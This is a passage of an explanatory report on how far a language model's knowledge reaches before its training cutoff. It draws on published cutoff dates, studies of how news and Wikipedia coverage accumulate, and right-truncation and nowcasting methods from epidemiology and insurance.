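# Estimating what a language model knows about recent events when its training data stops early

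## What a training cutoff is and why knowledge fades before it

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It acquires most of what it can state about the world during pretraining, when its developer adjusts its internal numbers (the weights) to improve its predictions on a very large collection of text (the corpus). The developer assembles the corpus from web pages, books, code and private or licensed material, and removes duplicates and unwanted text. Collection eventually stops, and the date of the newest documents is the training cutoff. The weights hold no record of anything that happened after that date.

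After pretraining, the developer turns the raw predictor into an assistant in a stage called post-training, using example answers, ratings of the model's outputs and similar material. This material is much smaller than the pretraining corpus and mostly shapes behavior, but it can contain facts, and some of it can be newer. A single cutoff date is therefore a simplification, because different kinds of training text may end at different times.

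A model's knowledge of the months just before its cutoff can be less extensive and reliable than its knowledge of earlier years, even though its training data covers those months. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, lists two dates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the October 2025 version of *Choosing a model*, a documentation page for programmers. The training data ran through July 2025, but the model's knowledge was "most extensive and reliable" only through January 2025.

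Both dates can be right, because the July date refers to documents and the January date refers to events. People keep writing about an event long after it happens. A national election produces results the same night, analysis for some weeks, court rulings and academic studies over the next year or two, and passing mentions for decades. The mention delay is the time between an event and the writing of a document that mentions it. If the training data end at date T and an event happens at date t, the event's age when the data end is a = T - t, and the corpus can include a document about the event only if the document's mention delay is no longer than a. With T at the end of July 2025, people have had six months to write about an event from late January but only a few days to write about one from late July. The training data contain only a handful of early reports of the July event, if any,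 so the model has had much less chance to learn about it.

### Several dates under one name

"Cutoff" can refer to several dates. The training data end, T, is the date of the newest documents in the training corpus. The reported cutoff is the date the developer publishes, which may be T or earlier.

A model's effective cutoff is the date up to which it shows knowledge of a given kind of material, by a stated test and threshold. Researchers measure it by, for instance, asking the model about dated events. The same model can have different effective cutoffs for football results and software releases, and a stricter threshold will make both earlier. The January 2025 date that Anthropic gives resembles an effective cutoff, but Anthropic publishes no test or threshold with it, so this report treats it as a reported cutoff.

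The self-reported cutoff is the date a model gives when a user asks. One reason to distrust it is that a developer normally announces the date after closing the corpus, so the corpus does not include the announcement. Unless the developer supplies the date in post-training or in the instructions that accompany a conversation, the model bases its answer on the text it learned from. That text thins out well before T, so the answer may be too early.

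### What developers publish

Anthropic later gave each model its own page. In the table below, the cutoff dates for models up to Claude Haiku 4.5 come from *Choosing a model*. The later rows come from Anthropic's page for Claude Opus 4.5 and from the pages *Claude Opus 4.6*, *Claude Sonnet 4.6*, *Claude Fable 5*, *Claude Opus 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*.

| Model | Released | Reliable through | Training data through | Months between |
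|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Feb 2025 | Oct 2024 | Nov 2024 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Jan 2025 | Mar 2025 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | Jan 2025 | Jul 2025 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | Feb 2025 | Jul 2025 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | May 2025 | Aug 2025 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | May 2025 | Aug 2025 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Feb 2026 | Aug 2025 | Jan 2026 | 5 |
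| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 2026 | Jan 2026 | Jan 2026 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Jul 2026 | May 2026 | May 2026 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sep 2026 | Jun 2026 | Jun 2026 | 0 |

Anthropic's main listing no longer gives both dates for its newest models. The November 2026 version of *Models overview* gives only one date, June 2026, for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and refers readers to the company's Transparency Hub, a set of model summaries, for both dates. The hub (Anthropic, 2026) gives no cutoff for the three 5.5 models, and its October edition predates Fable 5.2. So the last models with both dates published are those at the bottom of the table, and for each of them the two dates are the same.

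Knowledge can still fade before the cutoff. Anthropic may have changed how it trains, for example by giving recent text more weight, or it may have changed what it reports, but it has published no explanation. The hub lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training material for recent Claude models, and a developer could use such text to repeat recent facts more often than the web had by the cutoff. But synthetic text can only repeat what was on record when it was generated. If investigators established the cause of a June accident in August, a corpus that ends in June cannot contain their finding.

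The older rows also need care, because the gap ranges from zero to six months. If the slow arrival of text were its only cause, the gap should be about the same for every model, since people write about events at about the same speed from year to year. Between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the training cutoff moved forward by four months, but the reliable date did not change.

Knowledge may fade before the training cutoff partly because some kinds of data ended earlier than others. For Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic dates the public internet text in the training mix to the same month as the reliable cutoff, while its documentation puts the end of the training data three to five months later. By those dates, the data from the later months was not public internet text. This doesn't explain Sonnet 4.5, whose internet text Anthropic dates to July 2025, the same month its training data ends.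 Sonnet 4.5 is therefore a better example of knowledge fading within the web text itself, although the evidence is still only Anthropic's description and not a measurement.

The published dates also don't always agree with one another. For Sonnet 4.6, the documentation lists August 2025 as the reliable date and January 2026 as the end of the training data. In June 2026, Anthropic's public help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* listed August 2025 as the end of the data. The hub gives May 2025 for both reliable knowledge and the internet text. Anyone who took one of these dates as T could be off by as much as eight months. The January date is also odd because Anthropic released the model on February 17, 2026, which leaves little time for a pretraining run on January's text. Most likely the newest text entered at a later stage and in smaller amounts, which would also help explain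 why the reliable date is five months earlier.

*Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), a model card (a short public description of a model) from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, shows the same unevenness. It gives March 2026 as the cutoff but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may be limited to January 2025, fourteen months earlier, in line with the rest of the Gemini 3 family. Google DeepMind built the model on an earlier Gemini 3 release, so the newer data may have covered some subjects and left knowledge of others unchanged. An earlier card, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, gives the same March 2026 cutoff without the warning. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gives a single cutoff date of April 30, 2026 for *GPT-6 Astra*, which doesn't show how well the model knows the events of that April or the winter before it.

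### The deployment gap

The deployment gap is the time between T and the moment a user is talking to the model. It starts at weeks or months, because the developer has to finish training and testing the model before release, and it grows for as long as the model stays in service. Opus 5 came out on July 24, 2026 with data through May, so its gap was about two months at release. Opus 4.6 came out five months after its data ended, and Anthropic has promised not to retire it before February 5, 2027, when the gap will be more than seventeen months.

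What the model learned about events shortly before T is thin but fixed, while the events after T are absent from its weights and increase in number every day. A developer can supply some of these later events through a search tool or through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives at the start of a conversation. On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes an example from a prompt for Claude. According to the prompt, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models in June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on July 1, and Claude knows of this "only from this notice".

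The two kinds of ignorance can add up. Suppose the newest material a model knows well is from January 2025, its training data end in July, and a user starts a conversation in December. If the model assumes it is still January, it is wrong by eleven months. The deployment gap from July to December accounts for five of them. The other six come from treating the drop in text after January as the end of the data.

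### Right truncation

That mistake is easy to make because the missing documents leave no trace. Statisticians know the problem from other records, and deaths are a familiar case. A death enters the official register only when somebody files the paperwork, which may take days or, after an inquest, much longer. Suppose that 1,000 people die every week, and that the registrar enters 500 of them during the week of death, 300 during the following week, 150 in the week after that and the last 50 in the fourth. At the end of any week, the register then looks like this:

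| Week of death | Deaths that occurred | Deaths in the register |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks ago | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two weeks ago | 1,000 | 950 |
| Last week | 1,000 | 800 |
| This week | 1,000 | 500 |

In the register, mortality seems to have halved within a month, although the actual death rate has not changed. The register is still missing 750 deaths from the last four weeks, and it has no blank entries to mark them. This is called right truncation, which means that items arriving after the collection date are missing from the data, and nothing in the data shows how many there are.

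Right censoring is milder than truncation because the missing items are known to exist. Suppose hospitals notified the registrar of every death immediately and sent the full papers later. At the end of this week, the registrar would have 1,000 notices and 500 completed entries, and would know that half the papers had not yet arrived. Under truncation, the registrar has only the 500 entries and doesn't know how many deaths occurred. There could have been 500 deaths with prompt paperwork or 5,000 with slow paperwork. Only older weeks, whose counts have had time to fill up, can show how quickly deaths are usually registered.

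Truncation also makes the delays in the data shorter, on average, than the true delays. If a death registered in the week it occurred counts as a delay of 1, one registered the following week as 2, and so on, the true average in this example is 1.75. The average over the 3,250 entries in the register is about 1.5, because the slowest registrations from recent weeks have not happened yet. Estimating the typical delay from existing records therefore underestimates how many deaths are still unregistered.

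A training corpus is truncated in the same way. Nothing in it marks the missing articles that people will write in October about a July event. Ten documents about that event may be nearly all that people ever write about it, or the first of ten thousand. Unlike a death, which is registered once so that the count eventually closes, an event may keep being mentioned indefinitely. Any total for the text about it therefore needs a fixed horizon, such as five years.

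To estimate what a model knows about the months before its cutoff, we first need to know how much of the text about those months had yet to appear when the data ended. That gives only a quantity of text, and a model may learn a fact from a few documents or fail to learn it from many, so we also need to know how much the model learned from the text that had already appeared. The last question is what the model should say about a recent fact, its own cutoff, and today's date, given that its knowledge is thin before the cutoff and absent after it.

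## How text about an event accumulates and reaches a training corpus

People write text about an event, and a developer then collects it into a training corpus. Both steps take time, and collection loses some of the text.

### The first days

Some text about an event is written before it happens. Newspapers preview elections, and forecasters track a hurricane for days before landfall. Wikipedia already had an article on Britain's European Union referendum on June 22, 2016, the day before the vote, when participants in the study *Ongoing Events in Wikipedia* (2018) began collecting data. A corpus ending that evening could have contained the date, the question and the arguments on each side, but not the result. The number of documents that name a scheduled event is therefore a poor guide to whether the corpus contains the outcome, and the relevant delay starts when the outcome becomes known.

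After a disaster or an attack, the surge in news coverage lasts about ten days. Lugos and Gruppi (2026), in *Tracking the Temporal Dynamics of News Coverage of Catastrophic and Violent Events*, collected 126,602 online articles surrounding twelve US disasters and attacks, from a week before each event to thirty days after it. Daily volume peaked on day five, at about 8% of the period's articles for disasters and 9% for attacks, compared with a usual 3%. It was back to normal after ten days. *When it Rains, it Pours* (2023) reports similar timing for 98 "media storms", stories that dominate the news for a while. Coverage rose within three days, fell steadily until day ten and then declined much more slowly.

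Both studies looked at big stories, and most topics fade sooner. *What Gets Media Attention and How Media Attention Evolves Over Time* (An and Kwak, 2017) examined the ten most covered topics in each of 196 countries and found that the median topic stayed on the list for one day.

The content of the articles also changes. In Lugos and Gruppi's data, early articles about attacks dealt with the shooting, the victims and the police, and by day 30 "legislation" and "suspect" had become prominent. A corpus that ends in the first week after an attack may contain hundreds of reports of it but nothing about its legal consequences.

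### The long tail

Legal proceedings can produce filings, rulings and appeals for years after an event. One of the events Lugos and Gruppi studied was the Buffalo shooting. In April 2025, nearly three years after it, USA Today was still reporting on the gunman's request to move his trial. A book about an event often takes more than a year to write and publish.

Deaths of public figures provide a good daily measurement of this tail. West, Leskovec and Potts (2021), in *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media*, tracked 2,362 people in English-language online news for a year before and a year after they died. Mentions jumped on the day of death and the day after, dropped steeply for about a month and then leveled off. The average curve fits the formula

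S(d) = k · d^(−1.34) + c

where S(d) is the share of a day's articles that mention the person d days after the death, k sets the size of the burst and c is a constant background. The burst falls below the background after 14 days, so k must be about 34 times c. Adding up the curve day by day gives the share of the first year's mentions that exist by each date:

| Days since death | Share of the burst | Share of all mentions |
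|---|---|---|
| 7 | 65% | 17% |
| 30 | 83% | 26% |
| 90 | 92% | 41% |
| 180 | 97% | 61% |
| 360 | 100% | 100% |

These figures are rough because they leave out the day of death and because the fitted curve describes a typical person, not the total volume of news. Still, the two columns are far apart, and it isn't obvious which one to use. The background is about as high as it was before the person died, so most of the later articles would have appeared anyway. Almost all the articles prompted by the death appear in the burst. But an article from the following spring that refers to "the late senator" also records the death. Text from which a model could learn about the death therefore accumulates at some rate between the two columns.

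The average also covers very different cases. West and colleagues found that mentions of 62% of the people spiked briefly after their deaths, then returned to their earlier level. The deaths of another 28% drew almost no attention. Mentions stayed well above their earlier level for 7% and tended to decline for the remaining 3%, who had been extremely prominent.

Researchers have fitted a different curve over longer periods. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) describes earlier work on citations of papers and patents and on online attention to songs, movies and biographies. A sum of two exponentials, one falling fast and one slowly, fits the yearly data. The paper argues that this pattern would not apply from day to day. West and colleagues tried the same formula on their daily data, and their own formula fitted better. The months before a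 training cutoff lie between the two time scales, so it would be unwise to apply either formula to them without checking it.

### Encyclopedia articles

Developers commonly train on Wikipedia, and its editors respond quickly to major events. Fetahu, Anand and Anand (2015) report in *How much is Wikipedia Lagging Behind News?* that the Japanese edition had an article on the 2011 Tōhoku earthquake within six minutes, and the English edition within an hour. Such articles also grow quickly. The article on the killing of Renee Good had reached 4,559 words, with 2,204 edits by 331 people, when Inside Story, an Australian magazine, checked it in 2026. Brian Keegan studied 3,000 articles about breaking news and found, according to the journalism site Nieman Lab, that one group of editors did much of the work in the first 24 hours and others took over once the story had settled.

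Wikipedia pages about the people involved in an event tend to appear after the article on the event. Fetahu and colleagues compared Wikipedia with the New York Times from 2001 to 2007 and found that Wikipedia often lagged by more than a year on people but only briefly on events. Wikipedia was new then, so the lags should be shorter now. The order probably still holds, since about 12% of the pages an event article links to are newer than the article.

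Articles about less prominent events can take much longer to appear. *Black Lives Matter in Wikipedia* (2016) examines 37 incidents in which African Americans died. Editors took more than a thousand days to create articles on two of them. As the protest movement grew, the average delay fell from 361 days to 51. Editors also wrote about earlier deaths, so the eventual volume of text about an event can depend on things that happen years later, which a count made in the first month could not have predicted.

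An article's length is a poor measure of this growth. *Cross-Language Evolution of Divergent Collective Memory Around the Arab Spring* (2024) found that the English article shrank sharply in 2012 because editors had moved material to another page. Editors were still changing the Arabic article in 2023, more than a decade after the uprisings began.

### Citations and the kind of event

Scientific citations are the best-measured analogue, because every citation has a date and the records cover more than a century. They also accumulate far more slowly than news. Yin and Wang (2017), in *The Time Dimension of Science*, find that citations typically peak around two years after publication and then decline slowly. Some papers take much longer to peak. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) analyzes 14.7 million papers, of which about 14% had not yet dropped to half their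 best yearly citation count when the data ended. Roughly 60% of that group were having their best year so far, so right truncation made it impossible to tell whether they had peaked.

A single delay distribution F(a) can serve for both heavily covered and obscure events if their coverage follows the same curve at different scales. Evidence from citations is mixed. *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact* (2013) models each paper with three numbers: its importance relative to other papers, how soon its citations peak, and how slowly they decline. In that model, the time a paper needs to collect most of its citations doesn't depend on its importance. But in the physics journals covered by Redner's *Citation Statistics from 110 Years of Physical Review*, little-cited papers receive their citations early or not at all, while the average citation comes 11.7 years after publication for papers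 with more than 100 citations and 18.9 years after for those with more than 1,000. Part of that difference may arise because old papers have had more time to collect citations.

*Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention* (2016) reports that after air crashes, views of the Wikipedia articles declined at a rate unrelated to the number of deaths, but for high-impact crashes the lasting level of attention followed the size of the initial surge. If the amount of text written about an event behaves like page views, large and small events of the same kind differ more in their long-term coverage than in their first weeks of coverage.

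Suppose a disaster, a scientific result and a minor appointment all happen six months before the data end. The burst of news about the disaster is long over, and the corpus can contain most of the basic facts, though not the official inquiry or the trials. The scientific paper is perhaps a year and a half from its citation peak, so the corpus may contain the paper itself, a press release and very little discussion. The appointment, such as that of a deputy head of a regional agency, may have produced one announcement on the first day. If nobody ever writes more about it, nothing is missing. But the official could become notable in three years and have a biography written that mentions the appointment. A delay curve fitted to disasters would make coverage of the scientific result look far more complete than it is.

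### What a crawl picks up

Text on the web reaches a corpus only if a crawler, a program that downloads pages, fetches it. Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose archives underlie most open training corpora, publishes a sample of the web roughly every month, in a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion pages. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) model the web as an urn from which every crawl draws a fraction of the pages, after which some pages disappear and new ones replace them.

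To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose each monthly crawl fetches 20% of pages and 10% of pages vanish between crawls. A new page has a 20% chance of being in the next crawl. If the crawler misses it, the page has to survive until the following month for another chance, and so on. Its chance of ever entering the archive is 0.2 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 71%. Crawls miss the pages that do get in an average of 2.6 times first. A corpus that ends after the first crawl would therefore contain only 28% of the new pages that would eventually have been archived, and it would also lack the articles nobody had written yet.

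The real web is less uniform. Paris and colleagues fit the data better by dividing it into a persistent core, which the crawler fetches every time, and a changing shell, which it samples. A well-connected national newspaper's site probably belongs to the core and a small town's news site to the shell, so the delay should be longest for events with the least coverage. Commercial crawlers may be quicker. *Carbon Dating The Web* (2013) notes that search engines usually found new pages soon after publication, and AI developers can run their own crawlers.

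Publishers and crawl operators also affect which text enters a corpus. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) report in *Dated Data* that Common Crawl removed New York Times articles from recent archives over copyright concerns and stopped collecting them. In 2017, Common Crawl began following links outward from the million most popular domains. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) found in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* that the number of distinct sites doubled that year in one widely used corpus and tripled in two others. Someone who counts pages per year to estimate how fast text accumulates could mistake such a change for a burst of writing.

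### Duplicates, filters and old copies

A new crawl contains plenty of old text. Cheng and colleagues searched open training corpora for copies of 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles and matched each copy to the closest monthly version between April 2016 and April 2023. One of these corpora, RedPajama, includes a complete Wikipedia from March 2023, but more than 80% of its copies of Wikipedia articles were versions from before 2023, mostly because its Common Crawl data held many older copies.

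Developers try to remove repeated text, but their methods miss a lot. C4's developers kept only one copy of any repeated three-sentence passage in that corpus, yet Cheng and colleagues found two documents in it that differed only in their spacing. RefinedWeb's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the corpus still contained Wikipedia text copied by other sites.

For recent knowledge, an old version of an article can be worse than a missing one. If a country changed its prime minister in January, every copy of the article from before January names the previous one, and together these copies can outweigh the correct version in training. Cheng and colleagues also measured effective cutoffs by testing the probabilities that models give to text, and found a cutoff of mid-2019 for RedPajama's model. The articles they tested were heavily edited and widely copied, so other kinds of text may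 be less affected. Developers may have improved their methods since, but outsiders can't check most of them. Marc Marone, one of the researchers, said in Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) that the team also tried its test on closed models but could not verify the results against the models' data.

Effective deduplication may also remove a larger share of the text about recent events than about older ones, though nobody seems to have measured this. Hundreds of newspapers may print the same agency report on the first day, and a thorough filter keeps only one copy. Later analyses differ more from one another and are more likely to survive, but recent events don't have them yet.

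Quality filters could have a similar effect, since a filter that selects educational pages may score a later explanation higher than a breaking report. Thomas and colleagues found that average quality scores in two filtered corpora changed little over the years, which is weak evidence against a strong bias by date. But they grouped pages by the year of the crawl, so their result can't show how a filter treats pages about last week's news.

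### How old the text in a real corpus is

The research institute Ai2 publishes the training data for its OLMo 2 family of models, so researchers can inspect it directly. It ends in December 2023. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) counted how often each year appears in the phrase "In [year]". The most frequent year was 2008 in the first and larger stage of pretraining, and 2010 in the second.

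Slow accumulation alone can't explain a peak fifteen years before the end of the data, since most of the news about 2015 was on the web by 2023. The peak must also reflect which documents the corpus contains, such as old web pages and scholarly text, and the phrase is more natural in histories than in news, where a reporter would write "on Tuesday". So the count is good evidence that recent years are thinly represented, but it is little help in estimating how sharply the amount of text falls over the final months.

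Later training stages can have the opposite effect. OLMo 2's second stage uses a smaller, more carefully selected mix, and its text appears to be more recent. van Adrichem and colleagues also counted which verbs follow "In [year] there". The first year for which "is", "are" and "will" outnumbered "was" and "were" was 2020 in the first stage's data and 2024 in the second's. When they counted years and verbs anywhere in the same sentence, that year moved from 2017 to 2023. The most frequent year in the example conversations used for post-training was 2023.

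Developers can also repeat chosen documents. The Pile, an older open corpus, includes its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. Cheng and colleagues report that models trained on the Pile had an effective cutoff for Wikipedia of March 2020, while a model trained on a deduplicated version had an earlier one.

Growth in the amount of writing also favors recent events, but it prolongs the accumulation of text about each event. Yin and Wang found that papers from 1970 received 7.87% more citations in 2013 than in 2006, because the number of new papers citing older work had grown. The web could behave similarly. If the share of documents that mention an event falls by 10% a year while the number of documents grows by 10%, the yearly number of mentions barely changes. With this growth, an event from last month gets more initial coverage than a similar event did ten years ago, but more text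 about it is also still to come. Growth can therefore raise the number of documents about an event in the corpus while lowering F(a), the share of the eventual text that has already appeared.

Some of the recent growth is machine-written. In two of the corpora that Thomas and colleagues examined, the estimated share of AI-generated text was flat until ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and then rose sharply. Such text makes recent crawls larger, but like the synthetic data developers generate for training, it may add little information about recent events.

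## How statisticians estimate counts that are still incomplete

Insurers and health departments also have to estimate counts before all the reports are in. An insurer closing its books in December may owe money for November accidents that no customer has reported yet. Actuaries, the statisticians of insurance, call these claims "incurred but not yet reported", and *Predicting IBNYR events and delays*, a 1989 paper, gives a method for predicting how many there are. Epidemiologists have the same problem with patients who fell ill this week but are still waiting for a test result. They call their estimate of the full number, including cases not yet reported, a nowcast. Unlike a forecast, it concerns events that have already happened.

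### The reporting triangle and the chain ladder

Suppose a health department records the week in which each patient fell ill and the week in which the report arrived. At the end of week C, its records look like this:

| Week of illness | Reports in the same week | One week later | Two weeks later | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| B | 60 | 36 | | 96 |
| C | 55 | | | 55 |

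This table is a reporting triangle. Each row is a week of illness, each column is a reporting delay, and the empty cells are for reports that have not arrived yet. In the first column, week C has 55 reports, about as many as weeks A and B had at the same stage. This suggests that the outbreak is not ending, even though the totals so far fall from 100 to 96 to 55.

Actuaries fill in such a table with a method called the chain ladder. It estimates how much a count grows from one delay to the next, using only the weeks that have already reached both. By the end of their first week, A and B had 110 reports between them. A week later they had 176, so the growth factor is 176/110 = 1.6. Only week A has reached a delay of two weeks. Its count went from 80 to 100, which gives a factor of 1.25. Week B still needs the second factor, and week C needs both:

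| Week of illness | Total so far | Still to apply | Estimated final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | nothing | 100 |
| B | 96 | × 1.25 | 120 |
| C | 55 | × 1.6 × 1.25 | 110 |

The outbreak has barely changed in three weeks. The same factors give the delay distribution F, the share of reports that have arrived by each delay. F is 1/(1.6 × 1.25), or 50%, in the week of illness and 1/1.25, or 80%, one week later. Dividing each raw total by its share gives the same estimates as the table.

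The calculation assumes that reports arrive at the same speed every week and that none take longer than two weeks. It is also sensitive to small numbers, because the factor of 1.25 depends on 20 late reports about a single week. If 30 had arrived instead, the factor would have been 1.375 and the estimate for week C would have been 121.

Pooling all 251 reports to measure the delay gives too low an estimate for week C, because the slow reports from weeks B and C are still missing. Of the 251 reports, 165 (66%) arrived in the week of illness, and dividing 55 by that share gives only about 84 cases. The same bias made the delays in the death register look too short. According to the guide *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, it is largest when an epidemic is growing, because more of the cases are then too recent for long delays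 to have shown up.

### What truncated delays can and cannot reveal

The chain ladder avoids this bias by comparing each week's count only with later counts for the same week. Probability theory leads to the same correction and also shows what statisticians cannot learn from the data.

Let f(d) be the share of all reports that arrive with a delay of exactly d, and F(d) the share that arrive with a delay of d or less. At the data end T, a report about date t can be in the data only if its delay is at most T − t. Given that it is there, the probability that its delay is d is

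f(d) / F(T − t)

Multiplying these ratios across all the reports gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed delays under a proposed delay distribution. Statisticians then choose the distribution with the highest likelihood. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) reviews this approach and several related methods.

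In the example, a report about week C can only have a delay of 0, so its ratio is f(0)/F(0) = 1 whatever the delay distribution is. The 55 reports about week C thus add nothing to the estimate of the delays. Week B helps to show how reports divide between delays of 0 and 1 week, and only week A shows how many take two weeks. The likelihood is largest when the shares of reports with delays of 0, 1 and 2 weeks are 50%, 30% and 20%, the same as the chain ladder gives.

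Suppose that one report in five takes longer than two weeks. The true shares for the first three delays would be 40%, 24% and 16%, adding up to 80%. Every f and every F would be smaller by the same proportion, so the ratios and the likelihood would not change. The true totals would be 125, 150 and about 138, but the triangle would be the same. The data identify F only up to the longest delay they could contain, and only as a share of the reports that arrive by then. Seaman and colleagues point out that the proportion of all reports that arrive by then could in principle be anything between 0 and 1.

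Right censoring would be a smaller problem, because the department would know the number of patients and could work out what share of the reports had arrived after one or two weeks. Under truncation, the department doesn't know the number of patients, so even the share that arrives in the first week is uncertain.

If older, complete records show that 80% of reports arrive within two weeks, an analyst can multiply the estimated F by 0.8. Without such records, analysts often assume that the delays follow a standard curve, fit it to the delays they can see, and use it to estimate the rest.

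Seaman and colleagues show how risky that is, using data on 304 people who had died with Covid-19 by April 5, 2020. These people died an average of 7.1 days after their first symptoms, and only 2% had lived longer than 30 days. The researchers fitted two standard curves (a gamma and a log-normal), each in four ways. Their estimates of the share of fatal cases that last more than 30 days ranged from 21% to 88%. Some of that spread came from different assumptions about how fast the epidemic was growing. The choice of curve also mattered a lot, even though the two curves looked much more alike over the delays that the researchers could check. A good fit to the observed delays is therefore weak evidence about longer ones. There could even be a separate group with much longer delays, such as patients who spend a long time on ventilators before they die.

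### Counting backward from the longest delay

Analysts of waiting times usually work forward. They take the reports that have not arrived before delay d and calculate what share of them arrive at d, a quantity called the hazard. With truncated data they can't do this for recent dates, because nobody knows how many reports are outstanding. Working backward solves the problem. The reverse-time hazard is

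g(d) = f(d) / F(d)

Analysts can estimate what share of the reports with a delay of d or less have a delay of exactly d. For any date at least d before the data end, all of those reports have arrived, so the analyst only needs to count them.

In the example, 20 of week A's 100 reports took two weeks, so g(2) = 0.2. Weeks A and B together have 176 reports with a delay of at most one week, and 66 of those took exactly one week, so g(1) = 66/176 = 0.375. The analyst then starts from the longest delay, where F(2) = 1, and removes one delay at a time:

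- F(1) = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8
- F(0) = 0.8 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.5

In general, F(d) is the product of 1 − g(i) over all delays i longer than d. This gives the same shares as the chain ladder, because 1 − g(1) = 110/176 is the reciprocal of the growth factor, 1.6.

Statisticians developed much of this theory during the AIDS epidemic. Many people learned that they had HIV only when they developed AIDS, years after infection. Early records of the time from infection to AIDS therefore included only people who had fallen ill quickly. Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1991), in *Regression models for right truncated data with applications to AIDS incubation times*, treated this incubation time and the lag in reporting as the same statistical problem. They built regression models on the reverse-time hazard, which let an analyst test whether delays differ between groups. In one of these models, the fraction of cases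 reported by any given time in one group is the fraction in another group raised to a fixed power. If one clinic has reported 50% of its cases after one week and 80% after two, a slower clinic with a power of 2 would have reported 25% and 64%.

In 1994, Lawless used the estimated F for nowcasting. Höhle and an der Heiden, in *Bayesian Nowcasting during the STEC O104:H4 Outbreak in Germany, 2011*, describe the formula, which divides the number of reports received so far by the share that should have arrived:

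estimated total for date t = reports received by T / F(T − t)

Insurers can use the same technique. *A machine learning approach based on survival analysis for IBNR frequencies* (2023) reverses time to estimate the delay between an accident and the claim. It requires the accident dates in the data to span a longer period than the longest possible delay. This condition prevents long delays from going unseen, but the insurer needs information from outside the data to know that it holds.

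The backward calculation is weakest at its first step, because the longest delays can be observed only for the oldest dates, and an error in that step carries over to every shorter delay. In the Covid-19 data, only two people had fallen ill early enough for a delay of 64 days to be observable. Seaman and colleagues therefore limited the delay to 31 days when they checked their fitted curves, since a delay of that length would have been observable for at least 20 people. As a result, their estimate of F described only deaths within 31 days.

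### The Bayesian version

Lawless's formula estimates zero cases when no reports have arrived, however many there were the week before. Its margin of error is based on a bell curve, which fits small counts poorly. Most newer methods instead build a probability model of the whole triangle and use it to calculate a range of plausible totals. They are Bayesian, meaning that they combine the data with a prior, which describes what values were plausible before the data were seen.

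Bastos, Economou and colleagues (2018), in *A modelling approach for correcting reporting delays in disease surveillance data*, build such a model from the chain ladder. Every cell of the triangle has an expected count, which is the expected total for its date multiplied by the probability of its delay:

expected count for date t and delay d = λ(t) × f(d)

Here λ(t) is the expected total for date t. If λ is 120 for week B and f(2) is 0.2, the model expects 24 more reports about week B. *A Bayesian spatio-temporal nowcasting model for public health decision-making and surveillance* (Kline, Hyder and colleagues, 2021) instead first draws a total for each date and then divides it among the delays. In the simplest case the two versions are mathematically equivalent.

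The next step is to smooth the estimates across dates. The chain ladder estimates each week separately, but infections this week lead to infections next week, so neighboring totals should be similar. Bastos and colleagues let the logarithm of λ(t) follow a random walk, in which each week's value is the previous week's plus a random step. The model estimates the typical step size from the data. When the newest week has few reports, its estimate stays close to those for the preceding weeks, but it can move away as more reports come in.

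The model also has to allow for irregular counts. The simplest distribution for counts, the Poisson, has a variance equal to its mean, so a cell with an expected count of 100 would usually be within about 10 of it. Real counts vary more, for example because an office sends several days' reports at once. The negative binomial distribution allows for this with an extra parameter φ. Its variance is λ(1 + λ/φ) for a cell with mean λ, so with a mean of 100 and φ = 10, the standard deviation is 33 instead of 10. *Nowcasting for Real-Time COVID-19 Tracking in New York City*, an evaluation of the city health department's nowcasts for March to May 2020, found that the negative binomial gave smaller errors and more reliable intervals than the Poisson.

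Delays can change too, so f can depend on the date as well as the delay. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* (Lison, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) describes a model in which the chance that an outstanding report arrives on a given day can change from week to week and differ between weekdays. The model can therefore account for offices that close on Sundays or fall behind during a surge, but it has more parameters to estimate from the same data.

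To make a prediction, a computer draws one plausible set of values for λ, f and φ, given the data and the prior. It uses them to draw a count for every empty cell, then adds these counts to the reports already received. Repeating this thousands of times gives thousands of possible totals for each recent date, and the middle 95% of them form that date's prediction interval.

A simplified calculation for week C shows the effect. Suppose the earlier weeks suggest a λ of about 120, with a standard deviation of 20, and exactly half of all reports arrive in the week of illness. To make the calculation possible by hand, suppose also that the counts are Poisson and λ has a gamma distribution. Given 55 reports so far, the model predicts about 57 more, for an estimated total of 112 with a 95% interval from about 94 to 132. If no reports had arrived for week C, the model's estimate would still be more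 than 20, while Lawless's formula would give zero.

### How well nowcasts have worked

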